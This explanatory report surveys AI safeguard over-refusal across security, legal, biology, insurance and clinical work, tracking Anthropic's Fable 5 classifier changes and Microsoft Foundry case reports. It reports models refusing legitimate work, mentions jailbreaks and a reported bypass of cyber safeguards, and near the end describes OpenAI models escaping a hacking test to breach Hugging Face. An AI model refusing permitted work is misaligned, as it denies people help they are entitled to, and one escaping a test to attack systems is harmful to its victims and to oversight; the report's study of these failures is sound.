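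The study also tested four introductions on 50 of the vulnerabilities. The user claimed to be a student, a member of the software's security team or an authorised penetration tester (someone hired to attack a client's systems to find weaknesses), or explained that the task was a benchmark. Three of the five models tested hardly changed their behaviour. Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe requests, down from 39 of 73 without an introduction to between 27 and 37 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with attacks, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 42 of 77 to between 16 and 39. Each model attempted each task only once, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

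Models were far more likely to help with requests for advice than with this hands-on work. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put questions from a public security forum to eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied in 199 of 200 cases on a set of 25 questions that experts had judged clearly legitimate. They complied in 75.3 per cent of cases when the questions had both harmful and legitimate uses or left the user's permission unclear. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 gave good enough answers to 98 per cent of ordinary users' requests for security advice. A provider that tested only such questions would largely miss the losses in code review.

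Claims of authority don't always lead to refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 simulated attacks by four models that had been told the work was authorised penetration testing. None of the models kept refusing after the software repeated the authorisation once. The study had no comparison without the claim, so the claim may have helped or made no difference. An earlier draft reported a 42 per cent refusal rate for Claude, but these turned out to be errors caused by a lack of capacity on Anthropic's servers.

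### Criminal-law requests to small local models

Courts and law firms often can't send confidential files to a commercial AI service, so some run small models on their own computers. Guides to using these models commonly advise lawyers to state their role. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effect of following this advice in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*.

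The researchers tested four models of about 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus, a Swiss model. They used no outside filters, so any refusals came from the models' training and the prompt. The requests were 1,000 harmless ones that look harmful, with 200 in each of five categories labelled violence, sexual, harmful, illegal and unethical. They sent each request on its own and with each of three openings. In one opening, the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, and in another, legal counsel for a national supreme court. The third was a jailbreak, an attempt to override the model's safety training by telling it that its usual restrictions did not apply.

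| Model | No opening | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Both legal roles clearly increased refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus. Gemma and Apertus refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer than when the user tried to override the models' safety training. Qwen's refusal rate hardly changed. Kucherenko and colleagues describe the increases as 2 to 20 times the original rate, but across all the English requests they ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 times for the other three models. The largest multiples come from cases where the model had originally refused almost nothing.

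The effect also depended on the language. With the supreme court opening, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4 to 25.1 per cent in French but only from 1.9 to 3.5 per cent in German. Llama's rose sharply in both, from 16.8 to 46.9 per cent in French and from 16.5 to 53.3 per cent in German. A Swiss court that tested Apertus only in German would miss most of the increase in refusals for its French-speaking staff.

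The researchers then divided the facts sections of 200 real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. The supreme court opening raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8 to 69.0 per cent in English, from 12.5 to 23.4 per cent in French and from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent in German. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1 to 19.3 per cent in French and by less than three points in the other two languages. Gemma and Qwen refused at most 0.5 per cent of requests with or without the opening. The largest increase was in English, a language the court does not use for its judgments. A clerk using Llama in German would avoid many more refusals by switching to Gemma or Qwen than by removing the opening.

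The team's first version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (June 2026), used only 30 real documents and detected refusals by keywords alone. The October version added a judge model, and the French and German results on the 1,000 requests hardly changed.

Other wordings of the two legal openings also increased refusals, by varying amounts. For Apertus, one reworded version raised refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200 requests. The study didn't test an opening with an irrelevant profession, such as "I am a gardener", so it's unclear whether the models reacted to legal authority or to any personal introduction before a sensitive request. Either way, a lawyer who follows the usual advice to state a role is more likely to be refused.

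### Whether a model should believe a claimed role

A model receives only text, and anyone can type that they are a lawyer or a penetration tester. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who claimed to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test the site's login system. The agent refused because it could not confirm the claim. Jones and colleagues consider the refusal right, but warn that agents would become useless to security professionals if they refused all such requests.

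Suspicion may also be reasonable because people who misuse models make the same claims. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learned to distrust claims of authority from jailbreak attempts that contained them. None of these studies measured how often attackers make such claims, but an invented example can illustrate their effect. Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, that attackers claim authority in 30 per cent of theirs, and that legitimate users do so in 5 per cent, roughly the share in the competition. Then 3 harmful requests and about 500 legitimate ones would contain a claim. A request with a claim would be about six times as likely to be harmful as the average request, but more than 99 per cent of requests with a claim would still be legitimate.

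Refusing because of the claim also does little to stop attackers, who can leave it out. If the model answers the same request without it, the refusal mainly affects honest people who explained themselves. A better rule would be to give an unverified claim no weight. This would also address the opposite error, seen in GPT-5.6 Terra, of helping with more attacks when the user offers an explanation.

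In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) similarly propose judging a request by its technical content, including how much it advances an attack, how much harm could result, how much skill it replaces, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. In their example, three leading models refused to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and erase the logs, but agreed when the same request had a different introduction. Judging the content would probably lead to refusal in both cases, since experts saw little defensive value in the request.

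The content of a request isn't always enough to decide whether to refuse it, because a defender and an attacker sometimes need the same thing. Jones and colleagues suggest that an agent should inspect its target before deciding. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on a harmless practice server that appeared under the address of a real website, but none in a more realistic test that used real websites with flawed pages inserted. Under their proposal, an agent would still refuse all tests of government, healthcare, power and transport systems, so a hospital's own security team would get no help.

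The other option is to verify identity outside the prompt. A provider or deployer can check who a customer is and what work they may do, then attach the permission to their account, so that a user can't get it by making a false claim. Linder and colleagues recommend levels of access based on such checks, and some providers already run verified-access programmes. A dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account could still misuse the permission, but the provider would know which account was used.

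*SudoBench* (2026) tested how well models use permissions supplied by the surrounding system. It contains pairs of workplace requests that look identical until the system states whether the user is authorised. When models had full information about permissions, they refused 86 per cent of unauthorised requests, up from 40 per cent, while the share of authorised requests they completed stayed between 61 and 63 per cent. Even with this information, some models refused authorised requests because the data was sensitive, and others misread the list of permissions and claimed that one was missing.

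Verified access can relax a classifier, but it can't remove refusals that come from the model's weights. A court that runs an open model on its own computers already controls who uses it, but the model may still react badly to the words "supreme court". The court can remove those words from its instructions, retrain the model or choose one that hardly reacts to them, such as Qwen 3.

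## One model's safeguards followed from launch to later updates

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers it knew were too broad, then changed them on dates it published. This case is closer to a before-and-after study than the audits of medical, security and legal requests, which mostly tested each model once and so can't show what happens when a provider changes its safeguards.

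Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, only to organisations it has vetted.

The changes described here were to classifiers, and safety training seems to cause very few of Fable's refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages, with the classifiers switched off. Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of the requests and Fable 5.1 refused none. When Anthropic added the built-in instructions from its chat app, the rates rose to 0.59 and 0.34 per cent. The test used Anthropic's own prompts, and it counted only refusals, so it could not detect degraded answers.

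### The launch and its safety margin

When Fable 5 came out on June 9, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and Anthropic said the classifiers would flag most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company widened the block because Fable 5 was more capable. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Gene therapy uses such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

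Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company decides which cybersecurity requests to block. It intends its classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that use software flaws to attack a system), and ambiguous ones, such as a search for flaws that could serve attack or defence. It adds a safety margin around these requests, so someone who gets slightly past a classifier will probably reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

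According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Anthropic released the model without waiting and accepted that false positives would frustrate legitimate users. People in other fields got the new model sooner, but many people with biology questions got answers from an older one.

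Anthropic said at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but the effect of the safeguards differed greatly between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures reduced Fable 5's overall score in one set of tests only to 74.92 per cent. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, and its rank from 2nd to 94th. That drop implies that the safeguards blocked roughly four in ten of those questions.

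Buyers who see only an average pass rate can also miss a lower rate on tasks that safeguards divert to another model. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, although those tasks may have been harder. The combined rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks.

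Anthropic also apologised for the hidden safeguard on AI development, Willison (2026) reported on June 11 in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

### The withdrawal and the new cyber classifier

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

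The model returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked that behaviour in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more.

Anthropic said that the behaviour in the report was routine defensive work and that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. The company tightened the safeguard around something it considered unlikely to be dangerous, and programmers lost some help with ordinary debugging. Accepting that loss to get the model back may still have been reasonable, since Anthropic developed the classifier in close cooperation with the government.

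### The August update to the biology classifier

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own platforms on August 6 and announced the change the next day. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

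Retraining the classifier can reduce the overlap between its scores for harmless and harmful requests, which raising the threshold cannot do. Xue and colleagues got a similar benefit by training the main model, rather than a classifier, on matched harmless examples.

Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about laboratory results, symptoms or biology lessons, and expected the model to help clinicians more. Anthropic did not try to restore the model for professional biology research. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5.

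### What the 85 per cent figure measures

In August, Anthropic reported that in its testing the update had reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85 per cent. In September, the company said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the safeguards fired 85 per cent less often than at launch on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

The August percentage covers all biology fallbacks, including those on dual-use research that Anthropic still wants to block, while the September percentage covers only harmless elementary questions. The two could be nearly equal if harmless questions made up almost all the fallbacks, or the September wording may be a loose restatement of the August result.

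If the August figure is right, the new classifier allows at least 85 per cent of the requests in the test that originally triggered a biology fallback. Most of the requests originally blocked were therefore ones that Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to stop, unless the new classifier is missing harmful ones.

Neither figure is a share of all biology questions. In the June audit, 48.6 per cent of consumer health questions fell back to another model. An 85 per cent reduction would bring that rate down to about 7 per cent. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because Anthropic's test may have used a different mix of questions.

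The effect on a product's total fallbacks depends on how many of them concern biology. If the cut is the same in every product:

drop in total fallbacks = biology's share of fallbacks × 85%

Suppose, using invented shares, that biology accounts for 60 per cent of fallbacks in a general chat app and 5 per cent in a coding tool. Total fallbacks would then fall by 51 per cent in the chat app but by only about 4 per cent in the coding tool, so an average across the two would be misleading. The effect may also differ between professions, with a family doctor noticing a large improvement and a toxicology laboratory noticing none.

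### The September change to the cyber safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with new cyber safeguards. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the main model's activations, screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines what the probe flags, and whether the traffic is blocked depends on both results.

Anthropic also changed the rule that the safeguards enforce. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program that its owner normally has. It is still not allowed to search compiled programs for flaws, because attackers are more likely to have only those. Penetration testing and writing exploits also remain blocked.

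In the same announcement, Anthropic said that the new safeguards blocked "60% fewer false positives" and that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, could expect about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session on average. These claims differ because an intervention can be a correct block.

Part of the reduction came from the new rule. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 100 requests, 40 of which were searches for flaws in source code. Allowing those searches removes 40 blocks without making the classifier more accurate. The classifier then needs to let through only 20 of the other 60 requests for the total reduction to reach 60 per cent. A security team benefits from both changes, but only those 20 requests would be evidence that the classifier had become better at recognising harmless requests.

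The starting point is unclear too. In the system card, Anthropic compared false positives with those of Fable 5 at launch, but in the announcement it compared interventions with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". That could mean the stricter safeguards introduced in July. If those had raised the number of blocks from 100 to 150, a 60 per cent cut would leave 60, which is only 40 per cent below the launch level. (These numbers are also invented.)

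The system card contains a more direct test of defensive work. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from users of two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, because Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin to account for its greater cyber abilities. A team that moves to a more capable model may therefore have more legitimate work blocked, even when the provider has improved its classifiers.

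Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying that users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

### The position since November

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are again the same model, and Fable keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's help page lists the same restricted areas for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity may go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or advanced AI development may go to Opus 5. Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity, although the models can help with routine tasks.

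One restriction appears to have become stricter. At launch, requests that Anthropic suspected of trying to copy the model's abilities were passed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and does not pass them to another model. An insurer whose prompt asks for the reasoning behind each claims decision could therefore get no answer, when it might previously have got one from Opus.

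In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that has fallen back from Fable to Opus stays with Opus until the user switches back. It may then fall back again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

Anthropic charges customers for requests that its classifiers for biology, copying or AI development block before any answer appears. It says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked before an answer begins, which implies that wrongful blocks are more common in that category.

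### Verified access for professionals

Professionals whose work falls in the restricted areas can apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's programmes give approved users access to Mythos, or to Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, but they do not remove the restrictions from Fable.

Anthropic's programme for security work, the *Cyber Verification Program*, originally covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had one level of access. As of its October 6 update, it has three levels and also covers Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1. Applicants need a paid plan, an account with billing set up, or a linked account on a supported cloud or other platform. An earlier version of the programme page said that the programme was free but that customers had to let Anthropic retain their data. Companies whose agreements barred Anthropic from keeping any data had to create a separate workspace for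 the programme.

According to Anthropic, professionals who use Claude through another company's product can apply to the programme only if the product supports it and that company gives them an enrolment link.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a notice sent to one customer in September, limited approval to a single organisation and the uses described in its application. Anthropic continued to monitor the account and could withdraw the permission. It also kept its default blocks on prohibited activities, such as stealing data on a large scale.

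Biologists waited longer for a remedy. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access to a less restricted model "in the coming weeks". By September 1, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. In November, Anthropic said it had recently expanded both programmes.

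OpenAI has similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers its main models to vetted organisations for approved purposes, which may include clinical and public-health work. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The terms also call for:

- channels for reporting misconduct
- controls against misuse by staff, such as regular reviews of who has access
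- a named person who oversees access to the programme
- notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse

A hospital could probably meet these conditions, but a two-doctor practice might struggle. The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. OpenAI runs another programme for selected institutions, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

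OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets verified users look for security flaws, analyse malicious software and check repairs, with further levels for riskier tasks. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July, describes industry complaints that, even after verification, the same request could get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. A model that finds flaws but will not demonstrate them therefore leaves users to confirm the danger themselves.

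These complaints predate the September and October changes, but some users were still unhappy afterwards. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer described asking Claude Code in November to look for security problems in a product the engineer was developing. It found one that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard blocked the fix. The engineer objected to waiting several business days for verification, handing over a passport or identity card, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. An open model eventually confirmed and fixed the problem.

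This is one angry account, and the post does not name the Claude model. But Anthropic classes repairing a known flaw as harmless work, so the block was probably a false positive rather than a deliberate restriction. Verification is a poor remedy for such cases, because the engineer should not have needed special permission. The identity check is also burdensome for someone with a five-minute task. Anthropic accepts only physical government documents in its general identity checks, and an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the document and a selfie.

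### What the dated changes can establish

Knowing when a classifier was updated helps identify the cause of a loss. A loss that begins on the day of an update probably comes from that update, but the strength of this evidence depends on what else changed at the time.

| Date | Safeguard change | Other known changes | Effect Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | None announced to the model | More false positives in routine coding, with no figure |
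| August 6 | Retrained biology classifier | Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback by this date | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | New cyber safeguards and a looser rule | New model, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |

The August update was the best chance for an outside test. Anthropic changed the classifier without announcing a new version of Fable, and customers on other companies' clouds were due to get the change later. A deployer with access to both Anthropic's platform and one of those clouds could have sent the same questions to each on the same day. If fallbacks had dropped only on Anthropic's platform, the classifier change would have been the likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

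The July change is harder to study from outside, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and withdrew it on June 12. In September, the model, the safeguards and the rule all changed together, so outsiders cannot separate their effects by comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also chose what to measure and had a commercial interest in showing improvement. It reported relative percentage reductions without the underlying rates, so a deployer cannot use them to predict how many requests a classifier will block. The company's warning about extra false positives in July is more credible than a favourable claim would be, because it was bad publicity for a product just returning to the market.

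Particular kinds of work can still suffer severe losses despite large average reductions. After the August and September improvements, the filter on Fable 5.1 blocked nearly every attempt in the *EnigmaForge* puzzle test.

Switching a safeguard off would reduce its false positives to zero, so fewer blocks do not show that it still catches harmful requests. Anthropic published separate evidence on this for cybersecurity. In the company's own test, the Fable 5.1 classifiers reached the maximum score for catching harmful examples. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing them and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. For the August biology update, Anthropic said only that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

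Both kinds of error need checking because one can fall while the other rises. Without the classifiers and built-in instructions, Fable 5.1 refused slightly fewer harmless requests than Fable 5, but it also handled fewer harmful requests safely (94.7 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent). With the chat app's instructions in place, both models handled about 99.5 per cent of harmful requests safely.

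## Case reports from insurance, clinical and security software

Doctors publish a case report when one patient's reaction to a medicine seems worth recording. The report describes the treatment, what happened next, whether changing the treatment helped, and what else could explain the outcome. Formal methods for judging side effects build on these same questions, which are also useful for assessing deployers' complaints about safeguards.

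| Case | Work attempted | Suspected safeguard | Change tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy transcription service, November 2025 | Writing up clinicians' notes | Microsoft's self-harm filter | Looser filters, then a request for an exemption | No visible change |
| Forensic engineering firm, February 2026 | Searching past accident cases | Microsoft's violence filter | Clinical wording in the assistant's instructions | Partial improvement |
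| Appointment-booking software, April 2026 | Booking medical appointments | Unclear: safety training or something specific to one data-centre region | Looser filters, then a move to another region | No effect, then reportedly solved |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Analysing an attacker's activity | Anthropic's safety classifiers | A different model on the company's own computers | Work completed |

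Filters or classifiers, not safety training, are the likeliest cause in three of the four. In the booking case the evidence points both ways.

### Accident descriptions

The forensic engineering firm's staff used their assistant in Microsoft Teams to search an index of case documents. Searches for forklift accidents ended in the error "ErrorBodyStreamBuffer was aborted", which shows only that the response was cut off. A timeout might cause the same error, but JDA found that clinical wording helped somewhat, which a timeout would not easily explain. The violence filter is therefore still the most likely cause.

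A Microsoft moderator replied within the hour that this was expected behaviour and that the filter reacts to factual descriptions of injuries even when a customer has set it to LOW. The moderator did not ask what JDA meant by "LOW", which can mean the strict setting. If JDA was using the strict setting, it could have fixed much of the problem by loosening the filter without anyone's permission. Otherwise, it could not have loosened the filter any further without permission.

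The moderator suggested three workarounds: summarising the search results before the assistant reads them, describing causes and contributing factors instead of events, or returning only structured details such as the equipment involved and the findings. Any of these might get a search past the filter, but they remove the sequence of events, which an engineer may need to find accidents similar to a new one. And if another model on the same platform writes the summaries, a filter will still check the original descriptions sent to that model.

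The moderator suggested getting approved as a managed customer as a lasting solution, but according to Microsoft's documentation, nobody can currently obtain that status. The thread ends there, so the outcome is unknown.

### A guide for insurers

JDA's firm is not an insurer, although its files describe the same events as many liability claims. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, a technical guide dated January 9, 2026, is written for insurers, and a note at the end gives its intended reader as an "Insurance Business AI Implementation Team". Nothing in the guide shows that Microsoft produced it, despite its title. It names no author or employer and is hosted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the account "calinl".

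The guide lists four problems under the heading "Current Challenges (Your Context)". The jailbreak filter blocked business forms, the sexual content filter flagged claims that contained medical or anatomical terms, the filters' logic was not transparent, and disabling them entirely would create compliance and security risks. The heading suggests that the author was describing a real client. If so, the guide is the closest thing here to a case report from an insurer, but it does not name the client, include an example of a blocked form or give any counts.

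The guide's explanation is that developers designed the filters for consumer products, while insurance files are full of injuries, anatomical terms and accidents. Accident reports use some of the same words as descriptions of violence, and personal injury claims use some of the same words as descriptions of self-harm. This fits both JDA's experience and the theory that safeguards react to text that resembles harmful content. The guide also lists liability clauses and compensation amounts as causes, which is less convincing because none of Microsoft's four harm categories covers them.

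The guide's main advice is to choose "Lowest blocking" for violence, sexual content and self-harm, so that the filters stop only high-severity text. It also recommends setting Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector of jailbreak attempts, to report what it finds without blocking it. The author expects the new thresholds to cut false positives by 70 to 80 per cent but offers no data. The guide's timetable schedules the collection of false-positive data for the first week, so the estimate seems to have been made before any measurement.

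The sample code is another reason for caution. It is meant to approve or hold back answers once the filters are set to report without blocking. When a request concerns claims, injuries or similar business, the code approves the answer as soon as it finds a rating of safe or low for sexual content, without checking the ratings for violence or self-harm. If an insurer copied the code, an answer with a high self-harm rating would therefore pass, even though the guide's written rules call for blocking it and sending it to a person.

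The guide also suggests instructing the model that it works for a licensed insurer and should treat all input as legitimate unless it is clearly malicious. That might help, but Kucherenko and colleagues found that stating a legal role made three of four small models refuse more. Those refusals came from safety training, so they don't show how an insurer's instructions would affect Microsoft's jailbreak filter. An insurer would have to test the wording on its own forms.

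### Anti-discrimination training and lawful risk assessment

Insurers lawfully charge people different prices according to risk, using factors such as age, lifestyle and location. A model trained to avoid discrimination might refuse to use such a factor or silently omit it, and no content filter controls this behaviour.

Laws on using factors such as gender to set insurance prices differ from place to place. *Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues) notes that California banned the use of gender in car insurance pricing in 2019 and Michigan in 2020, while the European Union has banned it for several kinds of personal insurance. A model that always ignored gender would be right in California but wrong for an insurer in a state that allows gender-based pricing.

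Huang and colleagues tested how AI models handle insurance claims. They gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a picture of the accident and details of the vehicle. They listed each claimant as male, female, non-binary or "not specified", with and without a name and a written account of the accident. The models estimated the payout, judged whether the claim was eligible and rated the damage, for a total of 133,248 evaluations.

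With the name and the account included, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Most of the differences involved non-binary claimants and claimants whose gender was not specified. When the name was present, GPT-4o estimated payouts $128 to $288 higher for the unspecified group. Without the name, that gap disappeared, and the model favoured non-binary claimants over men. Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude Sonnet models showed no significant differences in any condition.

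These differences are plain errors, because the payout for a dented door should not depend on the owner's gender. They are weak evidence about risk assessment, where a difference between groups can be both lawful and accurate. The study did not compare models with and without anti-discrimination training, so it cannot show whether such training caused the errors or prevented worse ones. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of job applications in which Gaebler and colleagues attributed moderate racial and gender disparities to training after pretraining. This makes an effect on insurance plausible, but the study of job applications did not measure one.

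Huang and colleagues advise insurers to repeat the audit whenever a model changes, because GPT-5 showed one significant disparity where its predecessor, GPT-4o, had shown seven. This recommendation also applies to refusals.

The insurance evidence is thin. It consists of a complaint from a related profession, an anonymous guide and an audit of a different problem. None of these describes a blocked claim at a named insurer or measures how anti-discrimination training affects lawful pricing. Insurers may have such cases in their own records, but they have little reason to publish them.

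### Psychotherapy notes

In *Azure OpenAI*, another post on Microsoft's forum, Müller (2025) described a transcription and documentation service for doctors that was already running well when its developers extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists. Microsoft's self-harm filter then blocked routine phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions".

Two of Müller's examples record that the patient was *not* at risk, so the safeguard appears to have reacted to the subject rather than the meaning. Clinicians can't omit these phrases, because their notes have to show that they assessed the risk. Müller had already relaxed the filters as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exemption. Support staff said they had forwarded the request, but nothing changed, and Müller warned that the company would have to switch providers.

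The doctors' version of the service ran on the same kind of technology and drew no similar complaint, which suggests that the psychiatric content caused the blocks. The comparison is rough, since Müller did not send the same sentences through both versions.

Müller wrote of blocks by "the model" as well as by the filter, so the model's own training could have produced some of the refusals. The cause could also be a configuration mistake, which nobody in the thread checked for. On Microsoft's platform, a customer who creates a looser filter must also attach it to the deployed model, or the old filter stays in force.

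Microsoft's moderator accepted that the phrases were harmless but explained that the system cannot reliably distinguish a clinical assessment from a statement of intent. The moderator said Microsoft could grant narrow exceptions for clinical services with enough safeguards, such as verified clinicians, patient consent and full access records. Müller's service already authenticated its clinicians and obtained patient consent.

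A volunteer moderator recommended Microsoft's speech-to-text models for the transcription because the content filters do not cover them. However, the language model that turns the transcript into a clinical note would still receive the phrases that trigger the filters. The moderator also suggested that clinicians review each raw transcript and pass on only redacted or approved sections. If clinicians removed the phrases, someone would have to put them back afterwards, and a note that reached the patient's file without them would lack the risk assessment. Approval alone would not help either, since the filter cannot detect that a clinician has approved a sentence.

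Finally, the moderator suggested labelling each note as psychiatric and written by an authenticated clinician, but warned that this might not work. Müller did not report trying any of these suggestions.

### Appointment booking

Mujtaba's software, which handled medical appointments and a job portal, received apologies instead of answers even with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest settings. Neither task has much to do with violence or self-harm, so those filters were unlikely to be the cause, which may be why loosening them had no effect.

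The replies suggested other possible causes. A Microsoft moderator thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models had tighter restrictions, which would suggest that the models' training was responsible, and proposed testing GPT-5.1 or 5.2. Another user suspected Prompt Shields and advised switching it off, but also described a built-in safety layer that customers can't adjust.

Six days after the first post, that user thanked Mujtaba for sharing a workaround. Mujtaba had apparently moved the software's model, GPT-5.4 mini, from Microsoft's "eastus2" region to "eastus", and the refusals had stopped. The only record of this in the thread is the other user's reply.

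If the report is accurate, safety training is less likely to have caused the refusals. A worded apology usually suggests that a refusal came from the model, but the same model should have the same weights in both regions, so something that differed between them would have contributed, such as an update to Microsoft's safeguards that had reached only one. The user preferred the explanation that an overloaded region returns a generic refusal instead of a capacity error, but offered no evidence for it.

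The move could also have changed more than the region, because Mujtaba would have had to set up the model again, perhaps with a newer version, a different filter configuration or altered instructions. The original instructions may have restricted the assistant to certain tasks, in which case the model was following its instructions when it replied "I cannot assist with that". Sending the same requests to both regions on the same day, with identical settings, would have ruled out most of these possibilities. If the cause was a fault in one region rather than a safety change, this case isn't an off-target effect.

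### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. It got in through the software that processes datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking abilities.

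Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how staff turned to AI to help investigate an attack. They wanted to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They began with leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

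Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no outside provider could block the investigators' requests. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally expect, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company.

The first account did not name the commercial models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they "refused a large part of that work", a phrase from Hugging Face's longer technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). This claim is weaker than the first account's statement that the commercial models "did not work". Forlini's article includes no response from Anthropic.

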